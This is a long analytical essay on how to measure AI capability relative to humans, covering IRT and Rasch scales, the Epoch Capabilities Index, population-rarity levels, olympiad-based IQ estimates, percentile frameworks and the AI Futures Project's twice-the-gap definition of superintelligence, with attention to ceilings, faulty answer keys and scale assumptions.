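Suppose Ann answers 80% of an easy set of questions and 50% of a hard set. Her log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so the hard set is 1.39 units harder. An AI takes only the hard set and scores 95%, which puts it 2.94 units above Ann. The latent-scale model predicts that the AI would score 98.7% on the easy set.

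As with Elo ratings, the zero of the scale is arbitrary. In the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary too, since doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the slopes doesn't change the model's predictions. Neither choice affects a gap multiple or a count of SDs. When psychologists calibrate a test on people, they often set the average ability to 0 and the SD to 1. An ability of 5 then means 5 SDs above the average person in the sample, which seems to be the unit that forecasters want.

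### Near a perfect score

On a test of ten questions, all with difficulty 0 and slope 1, someone who gets eight right has an estimated ability of ln(8/2), or 1.39, and someone who gets nine right has ln(9/1), or 2.20. For ten right answers the formula gives ln(10/0), which is infinite. The chance of a perfect score keeps rising with ability, from 62% at 3 to 94% at 5 and 99.95% at 10, so no finite ability fits best.

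A perfect score does set a lower limit on ability. With 95% confidence, ten out of ten means an ability of at least 1.05. A hundred out of a hundred raises the limit to 3.5, and a thousand out of a thousand raises it to 5.8. Every tenfold increase in the number of questions adds about 2.3 units.

Many programs avoid infinite estimates by assuming that abilities follow a normal curve, which makes extreme values unlikely. After ten right answers, the most likely ability is 1.6 if the assumed SD is 1 and 2.6 if it is 2. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the assumption, and every system with a perfect score gets the same estimate, whether it is slightly or vastly better than the best human.

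Scores just short of perfect are also uninformative. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, is approximately

standard error = 1 / √(sum of a²P(1 − P) over all the questions)

where P is the chance of a right answer. The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50% and shrinks towards zero as a question becomes too easy or too hard.

| Ability | Chance of a right answer | Standard error with ten questions |
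|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3.9 |

The last row understates the problem, because a test-taker with an ability of 5 gets all ten questions right 94% of the time, and a perfect score gives no estimate at all. Measuring this test-taker as precisely as the ten questions measure someone with an ability of 0 would take 376 questions of the same difficulty, or ten questions of difficulty 5. Test designers therefore write harder questions when they can. They can't do this beyond the expert ceiling, the level at which human experts can no longer supply harder questions or reliable answers.

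### Wrong answer keys

A few mistakes in the answer key also create a ceiling. Suppose a test has 100 questions with difficulty 0 and slope 1, and the key is wrong for three of them. A system that answers every question correctly then scores 97%. The next table assumes that no one's wrong answers match the mistakes in the key.

| True ability | Expected score | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.5% | −0.1 |
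| 3 | 92.4% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 96.4% | 3.3 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 3.5 |
| Answers everything correctly | 97.0% | 3.5 |

If the median person has an ability of 0, the best human 3 and the AI 8, the true gap multiple is (8 − 3)/(3 − 0), or about 1.7. The estimates from a test with a faulty answer key give 0.4. The errors in the key barely affect comparisons among ordinary people, but they remove most of the AI's lead. A system that had memorised the faulty key would score 100%, and its estimated ability would be infinite.

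Real tests contain enough errors for this to matter. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 AI models. Among 69 disputed questions, the key was wrong in 63 and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Those 63 errors alone limit a flawless test-taker to a score of 98.8%. The study may also have missed some errors, for instance where the models gave the same wrong answer as the key.

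Coding tests can be much worse. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of software engineering, are broken. If correct solutions always failed those tasks, a perfect programmer would score 70%. On a Rasch scale, that is only 0.85 units above a score of 50%.

IRT can help find such errors. If strong test-takers do worse on a question than weak ones, the fitted slope is negative, and the designer knows to check the answer key. But someone still has to establish the right answer. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has started auditing benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models.

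### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known latent scale for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who wanted to compare models over long periods even though most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or months. They treat each benchmark as a single question and use the percentage score in place of a right or wrong answer:

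score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The original fit covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It uses 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, because most models took only some of the tests. The program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. To fix the zero and the unit, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

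They suggest using the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a unit, which puts o1-mini half a unit above GPT-4. This is like measuring in units of human spread, with two familiar models in place of the median and the best human. They note a weakness that it shares with the human version: people have only vague intuitions about the models they know, and few could describe what a system two units ahead could do.

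The public index rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. By mid-2026 it drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and ProPakistani reported that it ranked 198 models.

| Model | Index score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 (fixed) |
| GPT-5 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

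Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the record of 174 in *The Epoch Brief*, and Lee reports the three scores below it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores can shift slightly as new results come in, because the program refits everything together.

Epoch AI says that only differences between index scores are meaningful. It describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index, and that the index has no maximum.

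Epoch AI also uses the intervals to measure the speed of progress, and finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 6 points a year among other models. It also finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Both findings depend on a point meaning the same thing at 120 as at 150.

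As in any IRT model, the top of the scale is the least certain. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a 90% confidence interval that extends 2.5 points below that score and 4.4 points above it.

### Placing people on the index

The index includes no human test-takers, so it has no unit based on human performance. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add one by collecting published human scores on the same benchmarks and entering groups of people into the model as if they were AI systems. The Lab reports its results on the index's original scale, and its own fit puts GPT-5 at 2.81.

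| Group | Position | Some of the scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 34.5% on MMLU, 88.4% on ScienceQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 40% on competition maths, 21.9% on GPQA Diamond |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA Diamond |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on competition maths, 90% on GeoBench |

GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and FrontierMath contains very hard math problems. GeoBench tests whether a model can work out where a photo was taken.

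GPT-5 was therefore 0.27 units above domain experts and slightly below a committee of them. Newer models are further ahead, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading GPT-5 by 24 index points. GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 20 index points, which corresponds to 0.68 or 0.84 units on the original scale, depending on the version of Sonnet. At that rate, Fable 5.2 would be at 3.6 to 3.8 units. The Policy Lab's fit seems to space models more widely than the original fit, and allowing for that raises the upper figure to about 4.1.

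On this rough conversion, Fable 5.2 is 1.1 to 1.5 units above domain experts, who are 2.0 units above the average human. If we count domain experts as the best humans, its gap multiple is 0.5 to 0.8. Fable 5.2 is still below the top performers, a level the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab expects models to reach around October 2027.

The human positions are estimated from very few scores, two to four for most groups, and those scores come from studies with different time limits, incentives and access to tools. The top performers are one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and one leading player of the photo-location game, so either score can change the estimate a lot. One of the committee's two scores, 79.6% on a finance benchmark, is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not a test result.

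The distances between groups also depend on how the test designers chose their questions. GPQA Diamond contains only questions that experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. This is why the non-experts scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Questions selected this way will show a wide gap between the two groups even if the groups differ less on science questions in general.

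These data cannot be used to count SDs, because each group enters the model as an average. They give the distance from the average human to the average expert, but not the spread among individual experts.

### Are the intervals real?

The main objection to latent scales is that their intervals come from the assumed curve. Replacing every ability and difficulty x in the Rasch model with e^x leaves all its predictions unchanged but changes the gap multiples, just as converting Elo ratings into playing strengths did in chess.

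Frederic Lord, who helped develop IRT, discussed this freedom in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1975). Any monotone transformation of ability fits the answers equally well if the questions' curves change to match.

Even if we keep to simple curves, several are available, and they disagree most near the top. Suppose a test consists of equally difficult questions, of which the median person answers 50% correctly, the best person 95% and an AI 99.9%.

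| Assumed curve | Median to best human | Best human to AI | Gap multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log (approaches 100% fastest) | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Normal | 1.64 | 1.45 | 0.88 |
| Logistic (the usual choice) | 2.94 | 3.96 | 1.35 |
| Cauchy (approaches 100% very slowly) | 6.31 | 312 | 49 |

All four curves fit these three scores perfectly. Questions of varied difficulty would help to rule out some of them, probably the Cauchy first. The normal and logistic curves are much harder to tell apart because, after rescaling, they never differ by more than about one percentage point. Yet here the gap between the AI and the best human is larger than the gap between the best human and the median on one of these two curves, and smaller on the other.

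Research on schoolchildren shows that the choice of scale can change a study's conclusions. Bond and Lang's *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013) examined two American datasets in which the gap in reading scores seemed to grow during the first years of school. Plausible order-preserving transformations of the scores greatly reduced this growth in one dataset and reversed it in the other. The psychologist Joel Michell makes the more basic criticism that his colleagues assume abilities are quantities and rarely test this. If abilities can only be ranked, there are no true intervals between them for a better model to estimate.

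The same argument applies to the acceleration in the Epoch index. Dividing all distances above the April 2024 level by 1.9 would remove the acceleration without changing the order of the models. One argument for the index's original scale is that this change would put a bend at the same point in the curve of every benchmark that spans that level. A scale on which many benchmarks follow one smooth shape is more convenient and gives simpler predictions. But we have no reason to expect capability itself to be spaced in the way that makes benchmark curves smoothest.

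#### The case for the Rasch model

Defenders of the Rasch model can give a better reply, that one unit of ability in the model multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, or about 2.7, on every question. This claim gives the unit a meaning outside the model, and the data can contradict this claim.

Ann scored 80% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. Suppose Ben scores 50% and 20%. Ann's odds of answering correctly are then four times his on both sets, which puts her 1.39 log-odds units (ln 4) ahead. If Ben had scored 35% on the hard set, her odds would be four times his on one set and 1.9 times on the other, and no choice of abilities and difficulties would fit all four scores. When a test passes this check across many people and questions, its log-odds units are equal in the same sense as Elo points. The choice between odds and log-odds remains open, as it does in chess.

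Most tests fail the check because their questions have different slopes. In the two-parameter model, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^a, where a is the question's slope. That factor is 1.6 for a slope of 0.5 and 7.4 for a slope of 2. The Epoch index allows different slopes, so its points don't correspond to any fixed change in the odds.

The slopes also affect how much progress the index shows. A rise from 12% to 88% on a benchmark counts as four units if its slope is 1 and two if its slope is 2. The program estimates the slope from models that also took other benchmarks, which works only if all the benchmarks share the logistic shape. Newer benchmarks may differ from older ones in more than difficulty and slope, for example because their designers choose tasks that current models can almost do. An apparent acceleration could then come partly from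 changes in the tests.

Mokken scaling drops the shared shape and assumes only that more able test-takers do better on every question. It fits many more tests, but the resulting scale is ordinal.

#### Answering questions and doing the work

Even a perfect Rasch scale measures only the odds of answering questions correctly. Winning games is most of what people mean by being good at chess, but a medical exam is only a proxy for being a good doctor. If a doctor gets 1% of the exam questions wrong and an AI gets 0.1% wrong, the AI is 2.3 units ahead on the scale. But the exam supplies the patient's symptoms, and much of a doctor's job is finding them out.

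Epoch's own tests show that a high index score doesn't guarantee good performance on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest index scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab gives a similar warning about its human baselines. When a reader objected that people at every level the models had supposedly passed still have jobs, the Lab replied that models match experts on closed-ended benchmark questions, but that this doesn't mean they can replace them.

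Latent scales predict some things beyond the tests they were fitted to. Ho and colleagues find that capability on their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete. This is good evidence that the scale puts models in a sensible order, but it doesn't establish that the intervals between them are right. Capability is close to linear in the logarithm of task length, so task length grows exponentially with capability, and the fit can't show which of the two, task length or its logarithm, has the right spacing.

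### When people and models find different questions hard

A human SD can serve as a unit for AI only if people and models are on the same scale, which requires roughly the same questions to be hard for both. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab included all 38 benchmarks, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts. The lab got a sensible order after removing 8 of the benchmarks.

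This happened because researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense questions, which are easy for people but have historically been hard for models. For example, nine people without special training scored 84% on a benchmark called SimpleBench. The fit's estimates of test difficulty come almost entirely from AI models' results, so scores like this produced high ability estimates for average people. Experts had mostly taken hard science tests, on which they lost points. When the group added estimates for some of the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human.

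Missing data is therefore part of the problem, but complete data wouldn't remove it. Suppose everyone answers both technical and common-sense questions, with these results:

| | Technical | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 30% | 90% |
| Expert | 80% | 90% |
| AI | 95% | 60% |

On the technical questions alone, the AI's lead over the expert is 0.70 times the expert's lead over the average person, measured in log-odds. If we average the log-odds and give technical questions 80% of the weight, this ratio falls to 0.50. With equal weights, the AI is slightly behind the expert. The best mix of questions depends on what we want to know, so we can't determine it from the fit.

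The human SD also depends on the mix of questions. People differ a lot on technical questions and very little on common-sense ones, so a system somewhat better than everyone at common sense could be many SDs ahead on the latter.

Differences among AI models are smaller. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the overall index but trails it by 3 on software engineering, 164 to 167. At 14 points a year, 3 points is about two and a half months of progress. A single scale summarizes models this similar tolerably well, but it fails much more seriously when it places the average human above the experts.

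Test designers can check whether one scale suits both people and models by estimating the questions' difficulties separately from each group's answers. If the two sets of difficulties fall on a straight line when plotted against each other, the scales differ only in their zero and unit, and a human SD can also be used as a unit for the models. Questions far from the line are unusually hard for one group, and designers can report them separately instead of including them in the average. A test of a narrow field, such as university physics, is more likely to pass this check than a test of many fields.

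This check works only up to around the level of the best human. If no person can answer a question, human answers give only a lower limit on its difficulty. If an AI solves such questions, its distance beyond the best human depends on difficulties estimated from AI answers alone, and nobody can test whether a human SD is still the same size there.

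## Population norms: how rare a matching human would be

Rarity is the share of a population that would do at least as well as the system. Measuring it requires only ranking performances, whereas a latent scale also relies on an assumed curve to set its intervals. If one adult in 1,000 can solve a problem, a system that solves it has matched a one-in-1,000 performance, regardless of the difficulty scale.

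Very small shares are awkward to compare, so researchers take logarithms. If a share p of the population answers a question correctly, the question's level is

level = −log_B(p)

where B is a chosen base. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a million can answer is at level 6. A system's own level is the level of the questions it answers correctly half the time.

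Including children in the population barely changes a question's level. If one adult in 1,000 can answer the question and no child can, it is at level 3 among adults and 3.15 among everyone, assuming children make up 30% of the population. Switching from specialists to the general public changes the level much more. A question that half of the world's million specialists can answer, and nobody else can, is at level 0.3 among specialists and 4.2 among all 8 billion people.

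### Where the tenfold steps come from

These levels were originally ratings of questions and did not involve counting people. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, which rates the demands of a question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three example questions per level. The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

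Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale using only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each demand level, fit a logistic curve, and take the level where the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from 2024, scores 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences. The calculation uses no other model's results. The ADeLe Team consider this an advantage over the Epoch index, whose scale can change whenever new models and benchmarks are added to the fit.

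The tenfold step is a rule of thumb. For knowledge, Zhou and colleagues thought of levels 1 to 5 as elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They considered how many people reach each stage and how specialised the subjects become, and judged that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l. They then applied this rule to all 18 scales.

They also give a stricter definition, under which a group of 10^l people has a 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly. This means about three people in 10^l can answer the question, whereas the logarithmic formula above gives one in 10^l. A level 3 question is therefore one that 1 person in 100, 1 in 330 or 1 in 1,000 can answer, depending on the definition.

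These definitions differ only by a constant of up to one level, so the distances between levels are the same under all of them, but the ratios are different. Zhou and colleagues intend a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3, but a shift of one level turns 6 and 3 into 5 and 2.

The ratings are still useful for prediction. The ADeLe Team tested the prediction method on 15 models and kinds of task that were new to it. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method identified which was which 73–85% of the time. This is good evidence that the rubrics capture what makes questions hard for models, but it doesn't show how many people can answer a question at each level.

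### Estimating how the whole world would do

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues collected human results on individual questions from five sources to replace the rule of thumb with data.

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 on reading, maths and science |
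| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 on maths and science |
| ICAR | Mostly students, average age about 26 in the main sample, three-quarters of them in the US | 25 on reasoning |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, recruited at ages 40–69 | 13 on reasoning, with a two-minute limit |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 on subjects from arithmetic to science |

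None of these groups resembles the world's population, so Romero and colleagues used language models to adjust the results. They gave the models each question, a description of the test and the people who took it, and the share who answered correctly. They then asked what share of everyone alive would succeed under similar conditions, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting and health. In one example, 19% of PISA pupils could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his pace, which puts the question at level 0.7 for those pupils. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the world population may be easier for AI to match than a sample of educated adults, because it includes babies and people with cognitive decline.

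Nobody knows the true figure for the world, so the researchers tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They gave five models the results of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them for the result of the full sample.

| Test | Average error of the five models | Average error if the subgroup's result is left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 percentage points | 6.8 |
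| PISA | 8.7–11.2 | not reported |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 | 12.9 |

The models' adjustments removed 37–56% of the error on ICAR, but on TIMSS, three of the five models' adjustments were worse than none. All five also tracked the relative difficulty of the questions less well, with correlations of 0.53–0.71 versus 0.83 for the unadjusted results.

The models' TIMSS estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the real results in a group of countries that includes the United States, England and Australia, but at 0.02 in a group that includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so an estimate for the whole world relies heavily on the kind of extrapolation that failed here. The test was also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the sample that the models had to predict.

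The models' estimates for the world population also differ from one another. On the TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's world estimates differ from the pupils' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, and those of the other four models differ by 43–45 points. If 60% of pupils answered a question correctly and each model's world estimate were lower by that model's average difference, the question would be at level 0.3 using DeepSeek's estimate and about 0.8 using the others.

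An error of a given number of percentage points also matters more as questions get harder. For a question that half the population can answer, a 3-point error changes the level by about 0.03. If the true share is 1%, an estimate of 4% moves the question from level 2 to level 1.4. If the true share is one in 100,000, the same 3-point error is 3,000 times the share. Even the good results on ICAR therefore do not support estimates at the upper levels.

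### Why the fitted bases differ from ten

Romero and colleagues checked whether each rubric level cuts the share of people who succeed to a tenth. For each kind of demand, they took the questions on which that demand was highest and averaged their estimated difficulty at each rubric level, measured in powers of ten. They then fitted a straight line through these averages. A slope of m means that each rubric level divides the share of people who succeed by 10^m, which is the fitted base.

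The next table shows some of their bases, with the rarities that follow from the logarithmic formula.

| Demand | Base | At level 5, one person succeeds in | Level that one person in 8 billion reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (length of the task) | 32 | 33 million | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 1.5 million | 8.0 |
| *Original assumption* | *10* | *100,000* | *9.9* |
| Metacognition (such as knowing what one knows) | 6.7 | 13,500 | 12 |
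| Knowledge | 5.1 | 3,400 | 14 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 16 | 41 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 3 | 99 |

The bases differ because the rubrics define levels in words, so a step up on one rubric need not be as hard as a step up on another. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes, so each level multiplies the number of chances to make a mistake. Romero and colleagues think the upper levels for comprehension and spatial reasoning are easier than intended and need harder questions.

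Guessing may also push some of the bases towards 1. All the ICAR and UK Biobank questions are multiple-choice. If nobody knows the answer to a four-option question, about a quarter of people will still get it right, so the question's level can't rise much above 0.6 however hard it is.

The fits are weak, since each line is based on at most five averages. For atypicality, meaning how unusual a question is, the line explains only 12% of the variation. For social understanding, the slope is negative, which would mean that more demanding questions are easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a lack of examples at the higher levels.

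What a score means depends heavily on the choice of base. Llama's score of 4.3 on natural science corresponds to one person in 20,000 with a base of 10, but one in about 1,100 with the fitted base for knowledge.

### The end of the ruler

With a base of 10 and about 8 billion people, a question that only one living person can answer is at level 9.9, and higher levels correspond to less than one person. Measuring a success rate of even one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of people who all attempt the same question, and ReliabilityBench had 189 people altogether. The rubrics' top category is "5 or above", which starts at one person in 100,000, and the best human is 80,000 times rarer than that. Any position near the best human therefore comes from extending a line that researchers fitted to much easier questions, largely with language models' guesses about how the world population would perform.

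Romero and colleagues defend human-based units by comparing them to a unit of length based on the average foot, which people can use to measure other things once they agree on it. A foot-long ruler can be laid end to end past the height of the tallest person, but there is no obvious way to do this with levels of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues intend their scales to be open-ended and suggest adding questions at levels 7 or 8 for stronger systems. Volume is easy to extend because time has its own unit and a task can take longer than a lifetime. For social understanding, someone would have to describe level 12 in words, and nobody could confirm by counting people that it was two steps above level 10.

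We can still calculate a gap multiple. The median person is at level 0.3 and the best at 9.9, so a gap multiple of 2 requires level 29, where one person in 10^29 would succeed. If we first convert rarity into SDs on a normal curve, a gap multiple of 2 requires one person in 10^80. The two answers differ by 51 levels, and a population of either size will never exist.

A system can also be beyond every human at a level much lower than 9.9, because fewer people can match the system across a whole test than can answer any one question. Suppose a test has ten questions from unrelated fields, and one person in ten can answer each. A system that gets half of them right is at level 1, but only about one person in 600 would get five or more. The difference grows with specialisation. At level 4, 800,000 people can answer any given question, but perhaps nobody could answer half of such questions across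 every science. These levels therefore understate how unusual a broadly knowledgeable system is.

### Olympiad scores as IQs

In July 2026, AI systems got perfect scores of 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, under the same official grading as the human contestants. One attempt that year to estimate how clever the systems were converted this result into an IQ. About one American every two years gets a perfect score, and about 4.1 million people are born in the US each year, so roughly one person in 8 million does this well. IQ scores are defined to follow a normal curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. One in 8 million is 5.16 SDs above the mean, which gives an IQ of 177. By the same method, a gold medal corresponds to an IQ of 171 and a place on the US team to 170.

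This calculation assumes that everyone who never entered would have failed. Most teenagers never try competition mathematics, and those who reach the olympiad have usually trained for years. If ten times as many Americans could have got a perfect score with the same training, the IQ would fall to 171, and if a hundred times as many could have, it would fall to 163. The figure for team members also depends on the contest's rules, because a national team has six places whatever the country's size. In a country with 41,000 births a year, the same calculation would give a team member an IQ of 154 instead of 170.

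The score also has a maximum, so 177 is only a lower limit, and it is presented as one in the calculation. The best AI result rose from 171 in 2025 to 177 in 2026 and can't rise any further on this contest, even though AI systems have since solved famous open problems.

The bell curve is a separate assumption. The highest IQ in a sample of 2,000 people is typically about 149, so a test normed on such a sample can't establish what 177 means. An IQ of 177 is another way of writing "one in 8 million", and the IQ scale makes unequal steps look equal. Gaining six points from 100 moves a person past about 16% of the population, while gaining six points from 171 makes them ten times rarer. Even the highest scorer among 8 billion people would only reach about 195.

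A rare result in one subject does not imply equally rare general intelligence. If performance in contest mathematics correlated at 0.6 with IQ, people at the one-in-8-million level in mathematics would have an average IQ of about 146.

### Percentile levels and representative samples

Testing a representative sample avoids the problem of who enters, because researchers choose the participants. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing a system with a representative sample of educated adults on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Each faculty gets its own percentile, so a system's strength in one can't hide a weakness in another.

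Sample size limits how rare a performance we can identify. If a system beats all n people in a random sample, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3/n of the population would match it. With 1,000 people, that upper limit is about one person in 330, or level 2.5. Establishing level 5 would take about 300,000 people. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability, and the strongest profile they describe in words is at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties.

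Far fewer than one person in 100 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be one in 10^20. The true share is far higher because people who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, but a system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten could still be more capable overall than anyone in the sample.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles as thresholds, which are levels 0.3, 1 and 2 on a base-10 rarity scale. If a field has a million skilled adults, the best of them is at level 6. The single grade between the 99th percentile and "Superhuman" therefore covers levels 2 to 6, which is two-thirds of the distance from a question everyone can answer (level 0) to the best human. These thresholds are practical to test, at least up to the 99th percentile, but they are coarsest among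 the people one would most want to compare with an advanced system.

The scale has no further grades above the best human. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table with the chess engine Stockfish at the top level, alongside AlphaZero, which learned several board games, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The chess program that passed the human champion in 2006 and the best engine of 2020 would therefore get the same grade, although about 650 rating points separate them.

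Other human norms stop even earlier. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a system up to 10% for each of ten abilities, and a total of 100% means that it matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. GPT-5 already has the full 10% for mathematics, so a later system that proves new theorems can't score any higher there. This ceiling is reasonable for a definition of human-level AI, but it prevents the score from measuring how far a system exceeds people.

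Comparing systems with groups instead of individuals extends the scale beyond the best individual human. Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent if it outperformed tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years and was also perhaps ten times faster. They considered an alternative definition, that adding a large group of people to the system makes practically no difference to its performance. They preferred the comparison with experts, partly because the alternative might set a much higher bar and partly because people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile. Neither definition provides a unit for measuring how far a system exceeds human performance. A group of 10,000 is a higher bar than a group of 100, but how much higher depends on how well the work can be divided.

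## Expert judgement: forecasts that count in human standard deviations

Forecasters often describe AI systems that don't exist yet, so they have no test scores or game results to work from. Some describe such a system by its place on the human distribution, extended past the best person. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines superintelligence this way. It requires a gap multiple of 2 and explains in footnotes how to measure the gap.

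### The twice-the-gap rule

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, forecast when AI will reach a series of milestones. Two of them use the rule:

- A superintelligent AI researcher leads the best human researcher at the top AI company by twice as much as that person leads the company's median researcher.
- An artificial superintelligence leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

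A gap multiple has no definite value until someone chooses a scale. Kokotajlo and colleagues choose normal scores, in three steps:

1. Imagine sampling without limit from the process that produced the relevant people, for example by drawing them from parallel Earths.
2. Find the AI's percentile in this endless population.
3. Convert the percentile into a normal score, s.

The AI qualifies when

s(AI) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

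The median person's normal score is zero, so the AI needs three times the best human's score.

In another footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues replace the actual median professional, because the threshold would otherwise depend on each profession's size and standards. They instead imagine training everyone who took the SAT, the US college admissions test, to do the job professionally, and use the median of that group. This makes the population the same for every job, but nobody can observe how well a typical SAT taker would design computer chips after years of training. They also limit the range of tasks by requiring that the AI be able to automate 95% of US remote jobs at this level, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

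Eight months earlier, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a slightly different rule in *Takeoff Forecast*. They measured the gap in the logarithm of the value of a researcher's work. If the best researcher's work is worth 4 times the median researcher's, the AI's work has to be worth 16 times the best researcher's. If this value is lognormal, as they assumed, equal steps in its logarithm are equal numbers of SDs and the two rules agree.

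Kokotajlo and Lifland also used the gap to estimate how long progress would take, assuming that each doubling of cumulative research effort moves AI a fixed number of SDs. In their simplest example, people need 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the median researcher and 5 more to match the best one, so the second stage multiplies total effort by 1.5. The last stage covers twice as many SDs, so it multiplies the total by 1.5², or 2.25, taking it from 15 years to about 34. That stage would therefore take people about 19 years without help from AI. Measuring the gap in SDs makes this calculation possible, but the result is very uncertain, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years.

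The definition has been stable since December 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts to earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised several of the model's numbers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* but kept the definition. As of late November, that was the AI Futures Project's latest update to the model.

### Between 7.5 and 15 SDs

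The number of SDs an AI needs depends on the size of the group from which the best human is drawn. The table uses the expected score of the best person in each group, in SDs above the mean, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| The best human is one of | Best human's score | Score the AI needs | People as good as the AI | Earths searched to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1 in 40 trillion | 400 billion |
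| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 1 in 10^22 | 10^19 |
| 2 million | 5.0 | 15 | 1 in 10^50 | 10^44 |

The first two rows are plausible sizes for the research staff of an AI company. The third is roughly the number of people who take the SAT in a year. One in 10^50 is like the odds of picking one particular atom at random from the whole Earth.

The threshold is three times the best human's score, so it triples any uncertainty about that score. If a company grew from 100 to 1,000 researchers of the same quality, the AI would have to score 2.2 SDs higher to qualify.

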